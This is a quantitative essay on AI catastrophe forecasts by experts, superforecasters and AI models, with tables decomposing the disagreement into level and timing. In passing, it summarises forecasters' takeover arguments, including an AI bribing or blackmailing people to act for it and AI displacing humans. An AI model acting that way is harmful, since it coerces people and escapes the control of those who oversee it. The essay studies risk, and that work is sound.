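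The fourteenfold jump after the first year is much harder to believe. The last column is a rough estimate of the danger from everything other than AI, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, and it rises sixfold in September 2027. Nuclear war is unlikely to become six times as probable that month. Some of the rise could come from people using AI to make weapons, if the models don't count AI as the proximate cause of the deaths. A slow catastrophe that began today might also take more than a year to kill 10% of humanity. But the simplest explanation is that the models, like people, give a very small round number when asked about the next twelve months. The average of 0.11% a year from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is safer to use than either of the two figures it combines.

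The institute also asked the models to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast. Under this assumption, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. A change at one date doesn't show whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely overall or makes it happen sooner, so the models would also have to give probabilities for 2050 and 2100 under the same assumption.

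In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, which is some reason to take these forecasts seriously. However, a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, so it has not tested forecasts for 2050.

### Level or timing in the 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts for the same three dates in 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts debated in teams from June and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the medians. For an AI catastrophe of the size that LEAP asked about, the AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, which here included any fall in the population below 5,000, the experts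 gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion. The hazards help to show what they were disagreeing about:

| Event and group | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
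| Catastrophe, experts | 0.043% a year | 0.24% a year | 0.15% a year |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0012% a year | 0.036% a year | 0.028% a year |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Extinction, experts | 0.0024% a year | 0.054% a year | 0.039% a year |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.000012% a year | 0.0015% a year | 0.0070% a year |
| Ratio | 200 | 36 | 5.5 |

The simplest disagreement about level would be one in which the experts think AI is some fixed number of times as dangerous as the superforecasters do, in every period. The ratio of the hazards would then stay the same. The simplest disagreement about timing would be one in which the superforecasters expect exactly what the experts expect, but some fixed number of years later. We can test both by building each kind of curve from the experts' answers, adjusting it to match the superforecasters' figure for 2100, and seeing how well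 it fits the earlier dates. (For the delayed curve, this means a delay of a little over sixty years.)

| Superforecasters' probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, actual answers | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts' hazard divided by 5.9 | 0.06% | 0.86% | 2.13% |
| Experts' curve, delayed | 0% | 0% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, actual answers | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
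| Experts' hazard divided by 8 | 0.003% | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| Experts' curve, delayed | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |

For catastrophe, a difference in level fits the forecasts much better than a delay does. No fixed delay could produce these forecasts, whatever the shape of the curve between the dates. The superforecasters give 2.13% by 2100, which is less than the experts' 5% by 2050, so they would have to be more than fifty years behind the experts. But they give 0.73% by 2050, which is more than the experts' 0.35% by 2030, so they would also have to be less than twenty years behind.

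The difference in level doesn't fit perfectly either, because the ratio before 2030 is 35 rather than about 6. The experts may also have expected dangerous AI sooner, but the higher ratio may equally mean nothing. It would have been in line with the later ratios if the superforecasters had answered 0.06% instead of 0.01%, and people probably can't intuitively tell those two probabilities apart.

The disagreement about extinction looks more like one about timing. The experts' hazard falls after 2050, while the superforecasters' rises almost fivefold, and the delayed curve misses the 2050 answer by only 0.03 percentage points. The argument that ruled out a fixed delay for catastrophe technically applies here too, but it depends on the difference between the superforecasters' 0.03% by 2050 and the experts' 0.02% by 2030, which is too small to rely on.

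A survey after the tournament also suggests a difference in timing. The organizers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 3%, and the experts' were 6% and 7%. These figures imply a hazard in the 22nd century of 0.020% a year for the superforecasters and 0.011% for the experts. The experts' hazard for that century is therefore about half the superforecasters', although their probability of extinction by 2100 was six times as high. This reversal is uncertain, because only 23 experts answered and one point of rounding could remove it. The question also didn't say that AI had to be the cause. When the organizers replaced AGI with a measure of explosive economic growth, the two groups' hazards for the 22nd century were equal, at about 0.02% a year.

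The tournament's pandemic forecasts give a clearer example of groups that disagree about one period and agree about another. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) converted them into annual risks and concluded that both groups expected a "time of perils", in which advances in biology make deadly engineered viruses more likely. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, and the experts gave 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. The experts' hazard is about five times the superforecasters' up to 2050. After 2050, both are 0.05% a year. The 2100 forecasts alone don't show that the groups disagree only about the period before 2050.

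None of these tests settles whether the two groups agree about the ultimate probability of an AI catastrophe, because their views on timing could differ in ways other than a fixed delay. For example, the superforecasters could believe that most of the danger comes after 2100 and is spread over centuries, in which case their ultimate probability might equal or exceed the experts'.

The tournament's experts seem much more worried than LEAP's, who gave 5% by 2100 after nearly four more years of rapid progress in AI. But the two panels are made up of different people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The AI models' forecasts of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 are very close to the 5% and 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022. The models search the web before answering and may well have found those figures, so their agreement should count for little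 as independent evidence.

### When nobody holds the median view

All of these curves join up medians, and the median for 2030 may come from a different person than the median for 2050. In the worst case, the resulting curve describes nobody. Suppose that three people each expect a short period of danger:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Jonas | 0% | 6% | 6% |
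| Karin | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Median | 0% | 3% | 6% |

Ines puts all the danger before 2031, Jonas puts it between 2031 and 2050, and Karin puts it after 2050. The medians of their forecasts imply no danger before 2031, then a hazard of 0.15% a year until 2050 and 0.06% a year until 2100. All three would reject that curve, because each thinks the danger is confined to a single period.

Calculating each person's hazards before taking the median would be worse here. In every period, two of the three people put the hazard at zero, so the median is zero throughout, although none of them thinks humanity is safe. No single curve can represent these three people. The problem could be smaller in a real survey, where views overlap more, but it could also explain why the LEAP experts' curve is so flat.

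The "experts' curve" also depends heavily on which experts are included. For its longer-range questions, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. The five AI experts who did this best gave medians of 0.03%, 0.5% and 3% for an AI catastrophe. Their hazard is 0.024% a year for 2031–2050, a tenth of the figure for all the AI experts, and it doubles after 2050, whereas the hazard for the whole group falls. Five people are too few to show which shape is right, but their forecasts do show that not all the experts expected the hazard to fall after 2050.

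### Reporting a range

An analyst who has everyone's answers should compute each person's hazards, then report the middle half of these hazards for each period and the number of people whose hazard rises, falls or peaks in a middle period. In the example above, the analyst would report one person of each kind, so readers would know that the group has no shared view about timing. They could not learn this from the medians.

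With only published medians, the analyst can at least allow for rounding. The LEAP experts' 0.3% could stand for anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, their 2% for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and their 5% for anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. Taking the most extreme combinations gives these ranges:

| Period | From the published medians | Allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2030 | 0.065% a year | 0.054–0.076% a year |
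| 2031–2050 | 0.086% a year | 0.058–0.114% a year |
| 2051–2100 | 0.062% a year | 0.041–0.083% a year |

The ranges aren't independent, because a higher figure for 2050 raises the second hazard and lowers the third. They also account only for rounding error, and the spread between forecasters is usually much larger.

The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Without these two models' forecasts for 2030, we can't compute their hazards from 2031 to 2050, but we can find upper limits by assuming that both of those forecasts were zero. The limits are 0.08% a year for Opus 5 and 0.39% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5's hazard is therefore lower than the LEAP experts' 0.086%, even though the models' median is more than three times the experts' figure. Opus 5 is an outlier, though. The models' median forecast for 2050 was 6%, which is the average of the middle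 two forecasts. Since neither of those can be above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%.

Graphs should show hazards computed this way as flat steps with a shaded band around them, because a smooth line would suggest year-by-year forecasts that nobody made. The cumulative curve is also uncertain between the forecast dates. Assuming a constant hazard from 2031 to 2050 puts the LEAP experts' probability of catastrophe by the end of 2040 at about 1.2%, but their answers imply only that it lies between 0.3% and 2%.

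After the last forecast date, the cumulative probability of catastrophe could rise as high as 100%. The experts' probability would reach 46% by 3000 if their hazard for 2051–2100 continued until then, but would stay at 5% if the hazard fell to zero at the end of 2100. Both outcomes are consistent with every answer the experts gave, so the graph should stop at 2100 unless someone has asked them about a later date.

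## Splitting a disagreement into whether and when

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about dates after 2100, as far ahead as 3023. We can use their results to estimate how much of a disagreement about 2100 is about timing. For a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, timing explains roughly 80% of the gap between the study's two groups on one calculation and all of it on another.

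### Two groups chosen to disagree

The study followed up on the 2022 tournament, in which months of discussion had barely changed anyone's mind about AI. Some readers suspected the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute responded by giving a few people far more time to consider each other's arguments.

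The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and gave good reasons for their forecasts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. To find them, the organizers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organizers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

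The work lasted eight weeks, from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The skeptics started by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

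The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had started. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the political response to AI that spring rather than the skeptics' arguments. The final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics, so the two ranges did not overlap.

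Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups disagree. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Some of the skeptics' arguments were about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, such as that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that nobody had shown that AIs would have that goal. They also argued that 2100 was too soon for AI capable of wiping out humanity, even if such AI would come eventually. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines both kinds of argument into one number.

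The forecasts also changed when people thought harder about dates. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out immediately, perhaps because the AI needs time to use up the Earth's resources. One skeptic raised a forecast of 0.1%, partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220.

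### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

The groups were somewhat closer, in relative terms, on less extreme events. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

One participant suggested a survey covering a wider range of outcomes and much later dates. It described six bad outcomes and asked for the probability of each before 2100. One of these, "very low well-being", meant that the median country would score below 4 out of 10 for how people rate their lives, compared with 5.7 in 2020–2022.

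| Outcome before 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
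| Very low well-being, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the six, asked as a separate question | 35% | 7.6% |

The concerned group mostly feared extinction, while the skeptics mostly feared a miserable world with people still in it, which they considered more likely than the concerned group did. The survey covered later dates only for the six outcomes combined, so the calculations below don't apply to extinction alone.

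Participants also gave the probability that one of the six would happen in 2100–2200, in 2200–3023, or not in the next thousand years. The survey told them to assume that nothing other than AI would cause extinction. This removes the main competing event, so the survival probability here is simply 1 − F. Counting 77 years from the survey to 2100, the medians give the following hazards. (All the hazards and shares in this section are calculations from the published medians, not results of the study.)

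| Period | Probability, concerned | Probability, skeptics | Hazard, concerned | Hazard, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% a year | 0.10% a year |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.047% a year | 0.14% a year |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% a year | 0.035% a year |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

The hazard curves cross. The concerned group's hazard is more than five times the skeptics' before 2100, but a third of the skeptics' in the following century. If humanity reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the concerned group's medians imply a 5% chance of one in the next hundred years, and the skeptics' imply 13%.

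The concerned group's curve drops steeply partly because of the cure-model effect, in which people who expected trouble are reassured when it doesn't come. But this effect can't fully explain why the curves cross, because even before any reassurance, the skeptics' probability of a bad outcome in the 22nd century was four times the concerned group's.

The skeptics' hazard for the last period, 2200–3023, is less certain because their medians add up to more than 100%. Calculating it from the 70% they gave for no bad outcome at all, instead of the 20% they gave for that period, halves it to 0.017% a year. The same method doubles the concerned group's hazard to 0.004%, which is still only a quarter of the skeptics'.

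The curves needn't cross exactly in 2100, since each hazard is an average over its period. If the concerned group expected nearly all the danger between 2040 and 2060, their hazard might drop below the skeptics' decades before 2100. The survey's first period is too long to show this.

A weaker sign of the same reversal had appeared in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a higher hazard than experts for the 22nd century. However, the skeptics all came from that tournament, so the two results aren't independent.

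### A formula from demography

The hazards show that the groups disagree about timing, but not how much of the 27.4-point gap before 2100 (35% minus 7.6%) comes from timing. Demographers have a standard way of answering such questions. Suppose one town has a higher death rate than another. Its people may be older, or people of the same age may be more likely to die there. In the 1950s the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between the rates into a part for each explanation, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* recounts. Researchers still use it, and *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, for example, applies it to separate the effects of mothers' ages and of multiple births from changes in the risk within each group of births.

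The method isn't limited to death rates or to populations. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* notes that it works whenever one quantity is the product of two others. The cumulative incidence is such a product, since F = π·G. For two forecasters, 1 and 2, and any date, the formula is

F₁ − F₂ = (π₁ − π₂) · (G₁ + G₂)/2 + (π₁ + π₂)/2 · (G₁ − G₂)

The first term, the *whether part*, is the difference in ultimate probability times the average of the two timing distributions at that date. It equals the gap the forecasters would have if they shared that average timing. The second term, the *when part*, is the gap they would have if they shared the average ultimate probability. The two parts always add up to the full gap, because multiplying them out leaves π₁G₁ − π₂G₂.

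The hypothetical forecasters from the first section illustrate this split. Anna and Bert both have a π of 40%, so the whether part is zero and the when part accounts for their whole 31-point gap for 2100. Carla and Dan have the same G, so their gap is entirely about whether. Edith and Frank both give about 20% for 2100 because two large disagreements almost cancel. Edith's π is 70 points lower than Frank's, which makes the whether part −43 points, but she expects the catastrophe much sooner, which makes the when part +42 points.

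### Dividing the gap before 2100

To use the formula, we need π for each group, which here means the probability of a bad outcome by 3023, the latest date in the survey. One way to get it is to subtract each group's median for "none" from 100%, which gives 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

Dividing the figures for 2100 by these gives G. If a bad outcome happens by 3023, the concerned group's medians put the chance that it comes before 2100 at 35/40, or 87.5%. The skeptics' put it at 7.6/30, or 25.3%. The two parts are then

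Whether: (0.40 − 0.30) × (0.875 + 0.253)/2 = 5.6 points

When: (0.40 + 0.30)/2 × (0.875 − 0.253) = 21.8 points

Timing therefore explains 79% of the gap.

We could also get π by adding up the medians for the three periods, which gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics. The skeptics' ultimate probability is now slightly higher, so the whether part becomes −0.3 points. The when part becomes 27.7 points, and the share explained by timing becomes 101%.

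A share above 100% means that the two parts have opposite signs. The groups' views on when catastrophe would happen would by themselves produce a slightly larger gap than the real one, and their views on whether it will happen reduce that gap a little. Points are clearer than percentages in such cases. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity center in Kazakhstan, had a similar result. Deaths fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight accounted for a fall of 8.01, while a shift in birthweights raised the rate by 0.45. The researchers reported these figures directly and withdrew an earlier statement that about 95% of the improvement came from lower mortality at a given weight.

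### Why the two calculations differ

The two calculations use the same survey, and they differ because medians don't have to add up. Three imaginary skeptics, whose medians are close to the real ones, show how this happens:

| | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 8% | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Milo | 4% | 6% | 20% | 70% |
| Nora | 8% | 12% | 0% | 80% |
| Median | 8% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

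Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 110%. The three people's total probabilities of a bad outcome are 40%, 30% and 20%, so the median total is 30%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 40%, which is higher than everyone's total except Lena's.

If each person's answers add up to 100%, subtracting the median answer for "none" from 100% always gives the correct median total, which is a good reason to prefer the calculation that puts timing at 79%. But that calculation still divides one median by another to get G. For Lena, Milo and Nora, it would give 8/30, or 27%, although the median of their own values of G (20%, 13% and 40%) is 20%.

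The concerned group's answers have a similar problem. Their medians for the six separate outcomes before 2100 add up to 23.5%, well below the 35% they gave for at least one of them happening. The skeptics' medians add up to 7.56%, almost exactly the 7.6% they gave. The concerned group's mismatch could again be an effect of taking medians, or some people may have given inconsistent answers. If 23.5% were closer to what the concerned group believed, the gap between the groups would be about 16 points instead of 27.

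With so few people, the result also depends heavily on individual answers. Timing would have explained the whole gap if the skeptics' median for "none" had been 60% instead of 70%, but only 54% of the gap if it had been 80%. A median of 60%, the concerned group's figure, would have been plausible because it was within the middle half of the skeptics' answers.

The proper solution is to calculate the two parts for each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues compared these pairs when they looked for evidence that might bring the groups closer together. But outsiders can't do the same for the long-run survey, because the study's public code and data package, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, includes each person's answers about possible pieces of evidence but not their answers about the next thousand years.

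### Changing the outer date and the weights

The split also depends on the outer date, because π is the probability of a bad outcome by that date. If the survey had stopped at 2200, adding the medians for the first two periods would give a π of 38% for the concerned group and 19.6% for the skeptics. The groups would seem to disagree strongly about whether a bad outcome happens, because one in 2300 would count as never happening.

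| Outer date | Whether part | When part | Share explained by timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 27.4 points | 0 points | 0% |
| 2200 | 12.0 points | 15.4 points | 56% |
| 3023, π from "none" | 5.6 points | 21.8 points | 79% |
| 3023, π from the sum of the periods | −0.3 points | 27.7 points | 101% |

With an outer date of 2100, the disagreement is by definition entirely about whether catastrophe happens, because both groups then have a G of 100% in 2100. The groups' beliefs are the same in every row, but with a later outer date, more of the skeptics' expected outcomes count as late instead of never, so we attribute more of the gap to timing. A date later than 3023 would probably continue the trend, since the skeptics' hazard was still several times the concerned group's in the last period. Any statement that timing explains 79% of the disagreement therefore has to include the outer date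 of 3023.

The analyst also has to choose weights. Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two groups, but other choices are possible. For example, we can turn the skeptics' 7.6% into the concerned group's 35% in two steps. Giving the skeptics the concerned group's timing first raises their probability for 2100 from 7.6% to 26.25% (30% × 87.5%). Raising their π to 40% then takes it to 35%. In this order, the change in timing accounts for 18.65 points, or 68% of the gap.

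If we raise π first, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises only to 10.1%, because the skeptics put most of the risk after 2100. Changing the timing then adds the remaining 24.9 points, or 91% of the gap. Kitagawa's formula averages timing's share over the two orders, which gives 79%.

Economists face the same choice when they use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to compare the wages of two groups. They can take their weights from one group, from the other, or from the average of both, as *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) explains. The central point of *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) is that this choice can reverse the conclusion. Here the conclusion holds with an outer date of 3023, because timing explains at least two thirds of the gap in every version. It reverses with an outer date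 of 2200, where timing explains 38% of the gap if we change it first and 74% if we change it last.

Kitagawa also had a version with three parts, which keeps the overlap separate instead of dividing it between the other two. Starting from the skeptics' forecasts, changing π alone adds 2.5 points, changing timing alone adds 18.7, and the other 6.2 appear only when both change. This version is more transparent, but harder to explain to people who want to know how much of their disagreement is about timing.

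Another option is to divide one forecast by the other, which avoids weights. The concerned group's probability for 2100 is 4.6 times the skeptics'. Their π is 1.33 times as high and their G is 3.45 times as high (1.33 × 3.45 ≈ 4.6), so timing is again the larger factor. This is probably the best way to describe a split between very small probabilities, where people care more about ratios than percentage points. It doesn't work if either forecaster gives zero, and the result still depends on the outer date.

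### What the timing gap consists of

Knowing that the skeptics expect bad outcomes later doesn't explain why they do. Kitagawa's method is an arithmetic decomposition and doesn't identify a mechanism, as *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* notes about its own use of the method. The survey's other questions and the participants' written arguments are better evidence of the reasons.

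The two groups roughly agreed on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. All six bad outcomes involve powerful AI, so we can apply the same formula again to separate the chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 from the chance of a bad outcome by then if it does. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to a product of any number of factors. The chance of a bad outcome, given powerful AI, is 40% for the concerned group and 8% for the skeptics. The difference over whether powerful AI exists by 2100 contributes −0.5 points to the 27.4-point gap, so it explains none of it.

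The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2045 and 2450. (The question required AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023.)

Not all of this 405-year gap is about timing. A person presumably names the year in which their overall probability passes 50%, so doubts about whether AI will ever displace humans also push the date back. Suppose two people agree that, if it ever happens, there is a 50% chance of it happening by 2080, and that the remaining chance halves every 57 years after that. If one gives it a 95% chance of ever happening and the other gives it 55%, they would answer 2084 and 2220, a difference of 136 years despite their agreement about timing. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which suggests that such doubts affected the group's median.

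Rosenberg and colleagues used the skeptics' written forecasts and three follow-up calls to look for the reasons behind the lag. One reason was that AI could outperform people at more than 95% of cognitive tasks and still leave a long tail of important tasks that only people can do. The skeptics compared this to self-driving cars. If the remaining tasks are essential to running a company or an army, people stay in control of it even though machines do most of the work.

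Another reason was that the skeptics expected AI to need physical skills, such as walking or picking up objects, before it could control resources in the physical world. According to Moravec's paradox, such skills are easy for people but often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Some skeptics also thought AI would run short of useful training data. Two said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, because they expected the gains from reading text to be limited.

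The skeptics also expected companies and the public to adopt new technology slowly. They argued that old technology often stays in use long after people predict it will disappear, and that inventions made by AI would also take time to spread. One skeptic, whom the study calls James, would have given a very different forecast for any of the next three centuries. On this view, it would take a long time to build such an AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and another long period for it to kill everyone.

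Finally, people might build powerful AI but decide not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%. Subtracting these figures and each group's chance of no powerful AI from 100% leaves the chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 and its use isn't limited in either way, which is about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. By the same formula, that difference explains about 4 points of the 27.4-point gap.

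The concerned group had answers to most of this. An AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do enough damage through computers. Each stage wouldn't necessarily be slow either, because AI that matched human researchers could speed up work on its successors. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether AI would shorten the delays that held back earlier technologies.

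The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the skeptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among experts, who disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

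Some of the skeptics' reasons concern whether catastrophe happens, not just when. Waiting for better robots, or for AI to take over the remaining human tasks, would only delay the danger, but a decision not to deploy AI could be permanent. Some skeptics also thought AI might remain a tool, as the internet has, or gradually merge with humanity, and neither has to end badly. The formula can't sort these arguments, because it counts a doubt as being about whether only if it led the skeptic to put more probability on "none".

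The skeptics also gave a 7.6% chance of a bad outcome before 2100 and another 12% in the century after, which a 405-year delay in the concerned group's forecast can't explain. With that delay, the danger would start only in the 25th century, and the skeptics would have given almost no chance of a bad outcome before 2200. Most of the risk they saw before 2100 came from very low well-being, which a dictator with powerful AI could cause while humans were still firmly in charge. Misuse by people was the largest single item. So the "when" part of the gap compares an early danger that is mostly extinction with a later one whose makeup the survey had no question about.

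## Interpreting agreement at long horizons

The skeptics and the concerned group were 27 percentage points apart on the probability of bad outcomes from AI before 2100, but only 10 points apart over the next thousand years, with the skeptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Some of their disagreement is about timing, but they agree less about AI than the thousand-year forecasts suggest.

### The case for agreement

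In their abstract, Rosenberg and colleagues claim only "greater agreement" about a broader set of risks over a thousand years. Ezra Karger, one of the study's authors, made a slightly stronger claim in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said both groups are concerned but have "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern". Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, went further. On her reading, even the skeptics aren't confident that AI will go well, and mainly think it will take longer to go badly.

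The 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* repeats the claim without most of its qualifications. It lists the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction by 2100 and, just below that, the skeptics' 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". The first figure comes from all the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, while the second comes from the 11 skeptics of 2023 and covers miserable futures in which nobody dies. Many readers will take the two figures as one group's forecasts for two dates.

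The skeptics' comments give the claim some support. Many of them considered their forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. But both comments are about how seriously to take a small probability, and someone can take a small probability seriously without expecting it to grow. A third skeptic looked further ahead and wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power", but AIs could have massive power without causing harm.

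### A broader event and a longer horizon

The most quoted disagreement in the study is about existential catastrophe by 2100, and the agreement is about six bad outcomes by 3023. Both the event and the horizon are different. Fortunately, the survey also covered the six outcomes before 2100, so we can change one at a time:

| Event and horizon | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
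| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of six bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Broadening the event divides the ratio by 36, and lengthening the horizon divides it by another 3.5. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, and on that scale broadening accounts for about three quarters of the fall. (This and the other calculations in this section use the published medians and are not results of the study.)

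The result is very different in percentage points. Broadening the event widened the gap by 7 points, and the longer horizon then narrowed it by 17. Both measures are valid, but the ratio is more natural for very small probabilities, and percentage points for counting how many possible futures the groups classify differently.

The groups are closer at the longer horizon on both measures, so the previous section's finding about timing still holds for the six outcomes. But this doesn't show that people who gave 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe would agree about it if they looked far enough ahead, because the researchers never asked for that forecast.

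We can set limits on the missing answers because a later date can't lower a probability, and practically every existential catastrophe would also count as one of the six bad outcomes. The skeptics' median for existential catastrophe by 3023 should therefore be between 0.12% and 30%, and the concerned group's between 20% and 40%. Within these limits, the concerned group's median could be anywhere from two-thirds of the skeptics' to 333 times it.

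Whether the groups agree about extinction by 3023 depends on how much of the risk they see after 2100 is a risk of extinction. Before 2100, extinction makes up less than 1% of the skeptics' risk (0.06 of 7.56 points, adding up the medians for separate outcomes) and about two thirds of the concerned group's (15.5 of 23.5 points). If those shares stayed the same until 3023, the skeptics would put extinction at 0.24% and the concerned group at 26%, still a factor of about 110 apart. If instead all the risk after 2100 were a risk of extinction, the figures would be 22% and 28%, and the groups really would agree.

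Some of the skeptics' arguments are about when catastrophe could happen, and others are about whether it would happen at all. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, raised a doubt about timing: people could "probably" build an AI capable of producing extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not within 77 years. Blake also argued that it is odd to expect an AI to hunt down every last human, since nobody in their right mind would try to do that to every cockroach on Earth. That argument, if sound, would apply equally well in 2700. Another skeptic, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow skeptics would find even this too high. A longer horizon makes it more likely that such an AI will exist, but doesn't obviously raise the chance that it would seek human extinction.

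### Convergence by arithmetic

Cumulative probabilities can also converge because none of them can exceed 100%. Suppose that Otto thinks AI catastrophe has a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and Petra thinks it is 1% a year, with no competing event:

| | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Petra | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
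| Ratio | 9.6 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Otto and Petra disagree by a factor of ten about the risk of catastrophe in each year. Someone who asked them only about the next ten thousand years would find that they agree completely. They do agree about whether catastrophe ever happens, but any two steady annual risks would produce that agreement, so we can't tell from it whether they see AI in the same way.

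The 100% ceiling on probabilities probably doesn't explain the convergence in the 2023 study, because the skeptics' 30% and the concerned group's 40% by 3023 are far below it. We can check by converting the forecasts to cumulative hazards, which have no upper limit. For the six outcomes before 2100, the concerned group's cumulative hazard is 0.43 and the skeptics' is 0.079, a ratio of 5.5. By 3023, they are 0.51 and 0.36, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio of probabilities falls about as much, so the ceiling explains very little of the convergence.

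If each group's hazard before 2100 had continued unchanged, the skeptics would have given 64% by 3023 and the concerned group 99.6%. Both gave far less, so both expect the danger to fade or think it may never have existed. Their forecasts get closer because the skeptics added 22 percentage points of risk after 2100, while the concerned group added only 5. That difference is substantive, not an artifact of the probability scale. But extending the earlier hazards forward is a useful check whenever two long-run forecasts are both high, because people who give 97% and 99% for the year 3000 may still have very different hazards.

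### Different futures behind the same total

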